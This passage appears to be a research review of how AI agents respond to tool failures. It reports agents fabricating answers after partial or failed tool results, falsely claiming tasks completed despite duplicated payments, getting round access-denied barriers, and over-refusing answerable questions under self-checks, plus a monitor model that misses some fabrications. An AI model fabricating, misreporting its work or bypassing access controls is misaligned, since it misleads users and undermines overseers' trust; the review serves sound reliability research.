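### From noticing to correcting

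An agent that notices a wrong value still has to replace it. RITE evaluates agents through to the final answer in nine workflows from real online shopping systems. In one example, a user mostly watches videos about local football, but one video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After a software update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

Zhang and colleagues started every model from the same recorded history, which ended in a correct value, an explicit failure or a plausible wrong value. They did this at 167 points in the workflows with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the range across the models:

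| What the history ended in | Agent noticed a problem | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | | 72–83% |
| Explicit failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

The rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because the stricter definition required the agent to identify the problem and act on it.

Wrong categories did the most damage. When a category was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed in 9.9% of runs and completed the task in 14.0%. They noticed wrong numbers more often, in 34.2% of runs. A range check can't catch a wrong label like "blockchain", which looks wrong only to someone who remembers what the user watches.

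Agents that noticed a problem completed the task in 65.5% of runs if they called the source tool again, and in 38.7% if they didn't. The repeat call never returned the wrong value, because the researchers had corrupted only the history. But when Dip and colleagues sent every call twice in a simulated catalogue with permanent faults, 74.4% of answers were still wrong.

Fresh data wasn't always enough in RITE either. One agent recovered two correct topics and then merged them, although the task asked for one.

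Even a definite warning may not stop an agent from using a bad value. Dip and colleagues ran the test that adds up counts in their simulated catalogue and varied what the harness did when a count failed. These are averages for seven open models:

| Harness's response to a failed count | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
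| Warn it and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Allowing models to answer without a number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% of runs, depending on the model. Withholding the count worked for every model, including three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of runs.

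Withholding mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. Correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% on six kinds of fault that the researchers added later, some of which the test can't detect.

The researchers also had the harness repair a failed count by another method. This recovered more correct answers, but on the six added faults it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which a user could not have told from correct ones.

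### What checking costs

False alarms add up over many tool results, even at a low rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 results are silently wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned rules would catch about eight of them and flag about 14 good results, so most alarms would be false. Their schema-only checker would catch five or six and flag 178 good results. Even with the learned rules, an agent that reads 100 good results has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occur independently.

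A false alarm does more harm when the harness withholds the result, which can discard a correct answer, than when it issues a warning and leaves the data available. Dip and colleagues therefore withhold a result only when it breaks a rule that any correct API must satisfy. If it breaks a learned rule, they just issue a warning.

Models raise many false alarms when they do the checking. An AI judge that could see the results of the counting test still flagged 13.9% of fault-free runs. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to run the test themselves, wrong answers on tasks with faults almost disappeared, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models seem to have mostly refused to answer. Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with an early monitor that used a model to judge whether a final answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and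 46 wrong ones.

Checks by a model also cost more and take longer. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their receipts with a second model that reviewed each call before it ran. The receipts increased the cost by 7% and task completion by 15 percentage points. The reviewer increased the cost by 498% and task completion by about four percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a run with a fault took 18.9 seconds with checks in code and 47.2 seconds with an AI judge. However, the code checks used more tokens than the judge, and the counting test sends at least two extra queries for each filtered count.

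In RITE, Zhang and colleagues told three models to stop before using any tool result and consider whether to verify it. The models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks than it did without the instruction.

Checks of format, fields and fixed limits take so little work that an agent can run them on every result. Checking a value against a second source is easier to justify when many later steps depend on it. In RITE, agents completed 30.9% of tasks when the wrong value came early in the workflow and 39.5% when it came late, even though they noticed the early errors more often.

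## Empty and incomplete results, and the answers agents invent from them

An empty result gives the agent no value to check. Suppose the agent in the sales example asks a payments database for September's refunds, filters on the status "refunded", and gets back `[]`. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Nothing matches, because no customer received a refund in September.
- The query is wrong. The database might record refunds under the status "returned", in which case the filter matches nothing.
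- The agent's account has no access to refund records. Some databases leave out rows that a user may not read and return no error.
- The tool failed. The query crashed, and the tool's code returned an empty list where it should have returned the error.
- The output got cut off. The database found refunds, but the tool dropped them, perhaps because the result was over a size limit.

The refunds are known to be zero only in the first case. In the others, an agent that subtracts nothing may overstate September's sales.

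### Finding out why a result is empty

A well-designed tool reports how many records matched and whether it cut anything off. Without that information, the agent can narrow down the cause with a few more queries:

1. Run a query known to return something. If the agent saw some August refunds earlier in the run, it can repeat the query for August. If they come back, the tool works, the account can read refunds and the status filter has the right value. If nothing comes back, the agent can ask for one of those refunds by its number. A result then points to the filter, and another empty list points to the tool or the account's access.
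2. Loosen one filter. The agent drops the status filter and keeps the dates. If September's payments appear, it can read the status on each and find that refunds are called "returned". It should drop only one filter at a time, or it won't know which one was at fault.
3. Compare the count with the rows. If the database counts nine matches and the list is empty, the tool lost the rows. The same comparison catches partial results, such as 50 rows when the count is 212.
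4. Try another source, such as the bank statement for September. The other queries all go through the same tool, so they may share a fault.

Comparing the count with the number of rows is worthwhile even when a result looks full. Dip and colleagues asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than they allow, and six returned fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error.

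A mistake in a filter can also produce too many records. Three of the APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, for example in a year. To detect an ignored filter, the researchers changed its value and checked whether the count changed. This exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. The test takes little effort, but it can wrongly flag a working filter if two values happen to have the same count.

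### When to report "none found"

An agent has good grounds to report "none found" when:

- a similar query through the same tool and account returned records that it should have returned
- the source accepts the name and value of every filter in the query
- the count is zero, and there is no sign that the tool left anything unsearched
- a second source agrees, if a mistake would be costly

An agent should limit its answer to what it searched. If it finds no refunds for September in the payments database, it should write "The payments database has no refunds dated 1–30 September 2026" rather than "There were no refunds in September", because a shop assistant may have paid a refund in cash and never entered it.

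If the agent can't meet these conditions, the number of refunds is unknown. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, includes cases where a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative. The agent passes if it reports the failure and says it cannot complete the task. It also passes if it clearly labels which parts of its output it could not verify. In the sales report, for example, it could give September's gross sales and mark the refunds as unknown. It doesn't pass if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

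Agents that answer "unknown" when a check fails give fewer wrong answers, but they also give fewer answers overall. Dip and colleagues combined their results for runs with and without faults to estimate this trade-off if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks, with 24.6% of the answers wrong. With a harness that withholds any count that fails a check, they would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong.

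### How often agents fabricate

In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication. The agents had eight tools for working with real files, SQLite databases, a restricted command shell and a local web server. A "permission denied" error came from the operating system itself. The 30 tasks each required a minimum of two to seven tool calls, and each had a known answer and a second route to it.

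In each faulted run, the researchers chose one call to fail. They used nine kinds of fault and ran each suitable combination of task and fault three times per model, for a total of 2,100 runs. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared in November 2026, so the best current agents may have lower rates than those below.

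| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of runs that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku recovered about equally often. When Claude Haiku didn't get the right answer, it fabricated one about half the time, while DeepSeek-V4 usually reported the failure or gave no result. Comparing only their success rates would miss this difference.

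The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
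| File or page not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In the partial-data runs, the tool returned only some of the rows or changed the numbers in a web response, without giving an error. Even DeepSeek fabricated answers in 27.2% of these runs. The 38.3% average probably understates the risk, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row. If every fabrication came from a run with damaged data, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

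Still, neither the kind of fault nor the model predicts fabrication well. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation and the model 3.8%. The rest came from other factors, such as chance and differences between tasks.

Agents rarely recovered from "permission denied" errors, partly because the researchers had stopped them from changing file permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after this error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%.

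Whether this should count as recovery is debatable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error, and any attempt to get round it counts as misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Changing the permission is helpful if the user owns the file and locked it by accident, but if an administrator locked it on purpose, the agent should stop and report the problem.

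### Partial data compared with no data

The nine faults differ in many ways, so the table doesn't prove that the partial data itself caused the fabrications. To test this, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in 27 tasks and varied only what it returned:

| Tool result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
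| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with a denial, partial data lowered the share of correct answers by 18.5 points and raised fabrication by 19.2, while the share of honest failures barely changed. This is probably because agents look for another way to get the data when they have none of it, but not when they have half. Empty results and denials differed by less than four points, with 324 runs of each, so the difference could be chance.

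Every model fabricated more often when given partial data than when given a denial, though the gap varied. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%.

The researchers call the cause silent ingestion: the agent accepts bad data when it first arrives and builds its answer on it. After persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried at least three times. These results don't support the other explanation the researchers considered, that agents retry a failing call until they run out of steps and then make something up.

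Runs with few retries have a higher fabrication rate partly because they include all the runs with partial data, which produces no visible error to retry. After a denial of access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that retrying makes agents honest.

In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating it helps. In this environment, a repeated call would have returned the same bad data.

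In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, when the tool cut off its output but reported success, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer (a made-up value or a false excuse) in only 3.5% of cases, less often than after an empty result. This seems to contradict Kaynar's results, but the two studies cut off different things. Each question in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* asked for one exact value, such as an account balance, and the output stopped before that value, so the model could detect that it was missing. Kaynar's agents often had to add up a table, which they could still do when rows were missing.

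Dishonest answers were more common when the tool returned other content where the requested value should have been. When it returned `#Zx!!` as the balance, 23.3% of answers were dishonest. In some of the study's fabrications, the agent presented such text as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!"

### Why a grounding check can pass a wrong total

A grounding check tests, usually in code, whether the values in an answer appear in the tool results or follow from them. It works well against invented numbers. If an agent reports a balance of $4,182.30 and no tool returned that figure, the check rejects the answer.

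This check works badly on the revenue table, where an agent reported a total of 32,000 when the true total was 48,750. Suppose the table has six rows and the file reader returned three of them: 12,000, 9,500 and 10,500. The check doesn't find 32,000 in the tool results, so it adds up the rows, gets the same total as the agent and passes the answer. The rows that make up the missing 16,750 aren't in the history, so no check limited to the history can find them.

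The agent or the harness could catch the error by checking the file's row count, because the file has six rows and the agent has only three. The count has to come from a call that the fault doesn't affect, because counting the rows already received would give three again. The agents in this study had a shell command for counting lines, which would have bypassed a faulty file reader.

Row counts can't detect wrong numbers in a table that has all its rows. The partial-data fault damaged some web responses in this way.

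### The Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then tried to reduce fabrication by adding a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call the Monitor. It has two jobs. Once an error appears in the run, it reviews every step and can add an instruction to the agent's next turn, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never work. It can do this up to five times per run. Its other job is to check the final answer, in four stages:

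1. Grounding. Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. Restating. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again, and the check repeats.
3. Recomputing. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code works it out from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This happens before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
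4. Drift. For the remaining answers, the model judges whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

A rejection comes with an instruction, and the agent can revise its answer once. This makes a mistaken rejection less harmful, since the agent can defend or restate a correct answer. The grounding stage is also lenient, as it would pass an answer with one real value and one invented value.

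| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the drift stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The two Llama models gained most. The smaller one's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and the larger one's rose from 33% to 55%. DeepSeek's share rose from 67.6% to 73.9%. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

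Some of the improvement may come from the Monitor's advice during the run rather than its checks on the answer. The Monitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is stronger than all four agents, and the weakest agents gained most. The study doesn't separate the two effects. Supervising the steps also accounts for most of the Monitor's model calls, averaging 6.4 per run, while the final check needs at most one.

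The recomputing stage also had a flaw. When the answer was a derived value, such as the total converted to euros in the sales example, the code sometimes calculated the wrong quantity and rejected a correct answer. The researchers therefore think the Monitor's gains are, if anything, understated.

Partial data was the largest source of fabrication, and the Monitor reduced the fabrication rate after this fault only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift stage, the rate was 40.7%. The Monitor starts supervising only after an error, and truncated data shows no error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The final check could not catch the missing rows either, because a total of the received rows passes both grounding and recomputing. Counting the rows before the agent uses a table would address this problem directly, but the study did not test that.

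### Written reasoning and honesty instructions

Agents fabricated more when they couldn't write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues reran all the tasks with this restriction, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. Agents therefore made up answers in many cases where they would otherwise have admitted failure. Fabrication rose in every model and with every fault, including from 38% to 52% with partial data. Written reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before using it.

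The researchers also tried an honesty prompt, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% and barely affected correct answers. Most of the benefit came after explicit errors. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after "permission denied" and from 13% to 7% when a login was required. With partial data, it went from 38% to 40%. An agent has no reason to think the instruction applies if it doesn't know its data is incomplete.

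Dip and colleagues found the same limit with wrong counts. When nothing indicated a problem, 73.3% of the agent's answers were wrong with a prompt that allowed it to answer "cannot be determined", compared with 74.0% without the prompt. Allowing that answer made a large difference once a check had produced a warning.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% across 688 questions when an instruction required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The instruction lists cases that count as failed, such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a status to report, reduced dishonest answers only to 6.5%.

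Adding the status line to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks also reduced dishonest answers, from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents. A program can read the line and send failed cases to a person. Nearly all answers marked FAILED were honest, but almost half of those that omitted the line contained fabrications.

Every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so the test could not show how often the line makes a model report failure when the data is fine. The GPT-5.6 models made a similar mistake when they had to run Dip and colleagues' checks themselves, refusing most questions they could have answered. The benchmark also had no truncated tables with a plausible total, where a model that doesn't notice the missing rows would presumably write `OK`.

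### Newer models with missing tools

OpenAI tested stronger models with Broken Search Tool, which it describes in the system card (its published report) for GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't say so. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both ran at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

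A related test on coding tasks counts false claims in a model's final message about the work it completed, the tools it had or the checks it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary users should see fewer such answers, because OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions its products use to prevent it.

Anthropic's models have also improved. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that need a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview answered 84.8% of them without making anything up, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and result, as if a shell or database had run. Claude Mythos Preview pointed out that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

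Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it is more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knows is false when a system prompt asks it to and the harm seems low, so a developer's prompt can still make its reports less honest.

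A missing tool is fairly easy to notice, so these results don't show that the same models would spot a truncated table or an ignored filter. The closest evidence is Dip and colleagues' test of three GPT-5.6 models on silently wrong counts. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. When the harness warned them and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 2.3% for Sol, but only to 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna.

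## Whether to retry, correct the call, switch tools or give up

An agent that knows a call has failed can repeat it, correct it, switch to another tool, ask the user, or report that it can't finish. The choice depends mainly on whether the failure is probably temporary and whether the failed call may already have changed something.

| Failure | Next action | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, lost connection or server error (500, 502, 503) while reading data | Repeat the call after a delay, and double the delay each time | After about three retries, use an equivalent tool |
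| Rate limit (429) | Wait as long as the tool asks, then repeat the call | Report the failure if the wait is too long for the task |
| Timeout or server error while changing something, such as making a payment | Find out whether the change happened, and repeat the call only if that is safe | Ask the user |
| Wrong argument, unknown field or malformed request | Read the tool's schema and correct the call | Ask the user for any value that no tool can supply |
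| Tool or record not found (404, 410) | Check the name or address once, then use an equivalent tool | Report the failure |
| Login expired or access denied (401, 403) | Log in again if the user has provided a login for this purpose | Ask the user for access |
| Result that fails a check | Repeat the call once, then try another source | Report the value as unknown |

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) gives similar rules for individual error codes. For example, its agent gives up on a 500 error after three or four attempts, but never retries with an invalid login, because the same login would fail again. A 403 error doesn't always end the task, because a website may return it just to block automated visitors, and the agent may find the same information elsewhere.

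### How often to retry

An immediate retry often fails for the same reason as the first call. If a server needs ten seconds to restart, five retries within one second will all fail. The usual solution is exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each failure. With waits of one, two, four and eight seconds, four retries cover 15 seconds. Programmers often add a small random amount to each wait so that programs that failed together don't all retry at once.

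Retries also need a limit, because each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose half of all failures are transient, and each retry of a transient failure succeeds half the time. After n failed retries, the chance that the failure is transient is 0.5 × 0.5^n / (0.5 × 0.5^n + 0.5), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + 2^n). The chance that the next retry succeeds is half that.

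| Failed retries so far | Chance that the failure is transient | Chance that the next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |

Three retries clear 88% of the transient failures, so further retries can fix few more. After two failed retries, the next one has only a 10% chance of getting the data. The agent should switch to another tool at that point if the other tool has a 15% chance and takes the same resources as a retry.

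The retry limit should depend on the error. If 90% of failures with a certain code are transient, the next retry still has a 26% chance of succeeding after three have failed. If only 10% are transient, even the first retry has just a 5% chance. These figures assume that each retry of a transient failure has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Quick retries during one outage aren't independent, so spacing them out makes each one more informative.

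Retries can multiply when several layers of software make them. If the agent tries a call four times, and the library underneath tries each of those calls four times, the server receives 16 requests.

Retries without a limit have caused real incidents. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) classed 6.0% of the 150 incident reports they collected from open-source projects and companies as infinite retries or deadlocked loops. In one, a tool returned malformed JSON and the system kept retrying over a weekend, which cost $2,400. The retry code had no backoff, and malformed JSON wasn't on its list of errors not to retry. Backoff would have slowed the spending, but only a retry limit or an entry on that list would have stopped it.

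A circuit breaker limits retries across a whole system. It counts a tool's recent failures and, when there are too many, blocks further calls for a while and immediately returns an error. Paul and Nandy set theirs to block calls for 30 seconds after five failures within 30 seconds. In their test system, this reduced the average number of components that a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. They tested only one system and acknowledge that they didn't compare their methods with ordinary retries and backoff.

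### Calls that may already have worked

Suppose an agent charges a customer £80. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. If it repeats the call, the customer pays £160.

A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Reading a file and setting an order's status to "shipped" are idempotent, but charging a card and sending an email are not. An idempotency key can make such a call safe to repeat. For a payment, the caller creates a unique ID and sends it with every attempt. If the service has already processed a payment with that ID, it returns the original confirmation instead of charging the card again.

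*UndoBench* (2026) measured what happens when a change goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Blind retries duplicated the change in 512 of 960 trials. With idempotency keys there were still 436 duplicates, all on services that ignored the keys and didn't check for repeated requests.

Without a key, the agent can look up whether the payment exists before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this greatly reduced duplicates while task success stayed high. But a lookup can't find a payment request that is still on its way to the service.

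Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested both remedies in 25,930 runs with nine models. The agents used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and had to carry out each action exactly once. When a confirmation got lost, six of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still on its way, the six strong models checked, found nothing and retried, which duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

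Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. If a payment request will arrive in ten minutes, every lookup until then gives the same answer as if the request were lost for good. To finish the task when a request is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point. Since it can't tell the difference, it will resend a delayed request at the same point, and if that is before the ten minutes are up, the customer pays twice.

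Waiting before checking a request works when the longest possible delay is short and known. In one test, every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, and 99% of runs had no duplicate or missing actions when the harness waited two minutes before checking. In another test, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and a one-hour wait raised the share of such runs to only 84%. When the harness automatically attached keys to requests, the share reached 94%, with an average of 1.5 minutes per run.

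Normally, only the billing service and one social media platform in this test accepted keys. The table shows how often four of the models caused duplicates before and after Li made every service accept them:

| What went wrong | Keys on some services | Keys on all services |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, although the action had worked | 21% | 6% |
| Only half of a batch went through before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
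| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs where they could. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness can prevent these duplicates by creating one key for each intended action and using it for every attempt.

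Leaving the choice of key to the model is also risky because the wording of a key's description can affect which one it uses. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases when the extra key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly.

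Waiting longer between attempts, known as backoff, doesn't make a retry safe. When Li added a common kind of automatic retry, with growing delays and up to three attempts, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The user may not learn that an action was duplicated, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

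The strong models caused fewer duplicates on a service where they couldn't look up earlier requests (13%) than on services where they could (28% to 31%). Without a lookup, they consulted a human operator in 87% of cases. With one, they relied on the result, even though it couldn't show a request that had yet to arrive.

### Correcting an invalid request

When a call fails because the request was wrong, the agent needs to find out what the tool accepts. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 recorded runs by three models on tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. The smallest model, Granite 4 Small, usually guessed the names of database tables and columns instead of looking them up. For example, it queried a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders".

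Some runs recovered after an error or two by listing the tables and reading the schema, while others kept guessing column names. In one type of failure, the model dropped the region filter and added up the orders for all regions, so the query ran but answered a different question.

Granite completed this task in 13 of 30 runs. When instructed to start with the schema tool, it completed all 30. But a schema lists a table's columns, not necessarily the values stored in them. In a related task, the model filtered on the region "SW" without checking how regions were written in the database, got a count of zero and accepted it.

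An agent can also get stuck in a loop while trying to correct the form of a call. In one run, Granite left out a closing brace when it tried to create a folder. The harness reported that the call wasn't valid JSON, but the model failed 19 more times, until it reached the 20-round limit. It repeated the same call, changed parts that were already right and switched tools, but never added the brace. A harness could detect this by comparing each new call with the last failed one. If the same mistake remains, it could stop the run or supply a correct example.

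The three models ran without extended reasoning, and stronger models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But reading the schema first takes one call, and a developer can ask for it in one sentence.

### How well agents choose in ToolMaze

ToolMaze tests whether agents choose the right response to a failure. Zhu and colleagues built it from 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the first level require a single chain of calls with no alternatives. At the second level, another tool or a short series of tools can replace one step. At the third, one series of tools can replace another. The fourth combines several such choices. The shortest solutions average about five calls at the first level and 11 at the fourth.

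Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four kinds of fault (explicit or silent, and transient or permanent). If several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first and leaves the others working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by luck, but it can always work around it if the task has an alternative tool.

The benchmark has two measures of recovery:

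- Recovery rate = runs in which the agent responded correctly to the fault / runs in which it met the fault. A correct response is to retry after a transient fault, use another route after a permanent one, or stop if there is no other route.
- Recovery cost = 1 − c\*/c for a run that succeeds, and 1 for a run that fails. Here c is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end, and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough.

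An agent that takes eight calls to finish when four would do has a recovery cost of 0.5. Runs that never reach the fault count as zero in the average, so an agent that goes wrong before the fault can appear to have a lower recovery cost than one that reaches it and fails.

Nine models took the test, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a prompt that warned them about tool failures, their average recovery rates were:

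| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 81% | 38% |
| **Silent** | 28% | 18% |

On average, agents did 37 points worse on silent failures than on explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, probably because agents already handled the explicit ones poorly. Explicit transient faults are the easiest to handle because they need only one retry, whereas a permanent fault requires the agent to find another route or recognise that none exists.

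Agents recovered best at the second level, where they could usually replace a failed tool directly. They did worse when they had no alternative and had to stop, and when they had many possible routes to search.

The warning in the prompt made a large difference for some models. It told the agent to check whether each result made sense, that other combinations of tools might work, and to stop and report the failed step if nothing worked. After explicit transient faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it. The higher figure is close to its 77% on tasks without faults, so the model could evidently retry but often didn't without the warning. After silent transient faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 6.8% to 43.3%.

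Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Across six open-weight models, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 points for each tenfold increase in size, 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in the recovery rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only six models and their developers trained them differently.

### Giving the agent more context or training

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks of customer service and tool calling. It fixes in advance whether the right response is to retry, switch tools or give up, so an agent that always retries can't do well by luck. Each call to a working tool has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per run. Seven models each attempted ten sets of tasks, and the faults lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points.

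The researchers then tried to improve recovery in two ways. They added a guide to the prompt, with a list of tools that can replace one another, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often earlier runs had recovered from each error with each tool. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. The table shows the share of 402 unseen shopping tasks that a small model, Qwen3-4B, completed:

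| | Without faults | With faults | With faults and extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With the guide | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The guide alone added 16.8 points, training alone added 6.3, and both together added 20.7. Much of the guide's benefit came from the list of substitutes and the rules. In a separate comparison, these added 10.5 points, while the estimates alone added 1.7. Updating the estimates after each run helped further, but an agent in real use can do this only if it is told whether the run succeeded.

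The guide helped most when the error was visible, because a list of substitute tools is only useful to an agent that knows it needs one. After server errors, the guide raised the success rate from 6.2% to 31.2%, and adding training raised it to 34.8%. When the tool returned a wrong fact, the guide lowered the success rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, and adding training raised it to 39.8%.

*PALADIN* also combines training with advice. Vuddanti and colleagues used GPT-5 to write more than 50,000 examples of agents recovering from failures, and trained four models on them. When a call fails, the system finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and gives the model the fix for it. Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate was 89.7% with this system, compared with 23.8% for the untrained model. Without the stored failures, the rate fell to 61.4%, so the lookup accounted for much of the gain.

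These rates are probably higher than the system would achieve with real tools. GPT-5 simulated the tools and also graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery actions. The tasks were also short, with Gemma taking about three steps on average.

Fission-GRPO, by contrast, trains a model on its own mistakes. It builds on GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at a task and learns from those that score above the group's average. The training signal for each attempt is roughly its score minus the average, divided by the spread of the scores. If all the attempts fail with the same score, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

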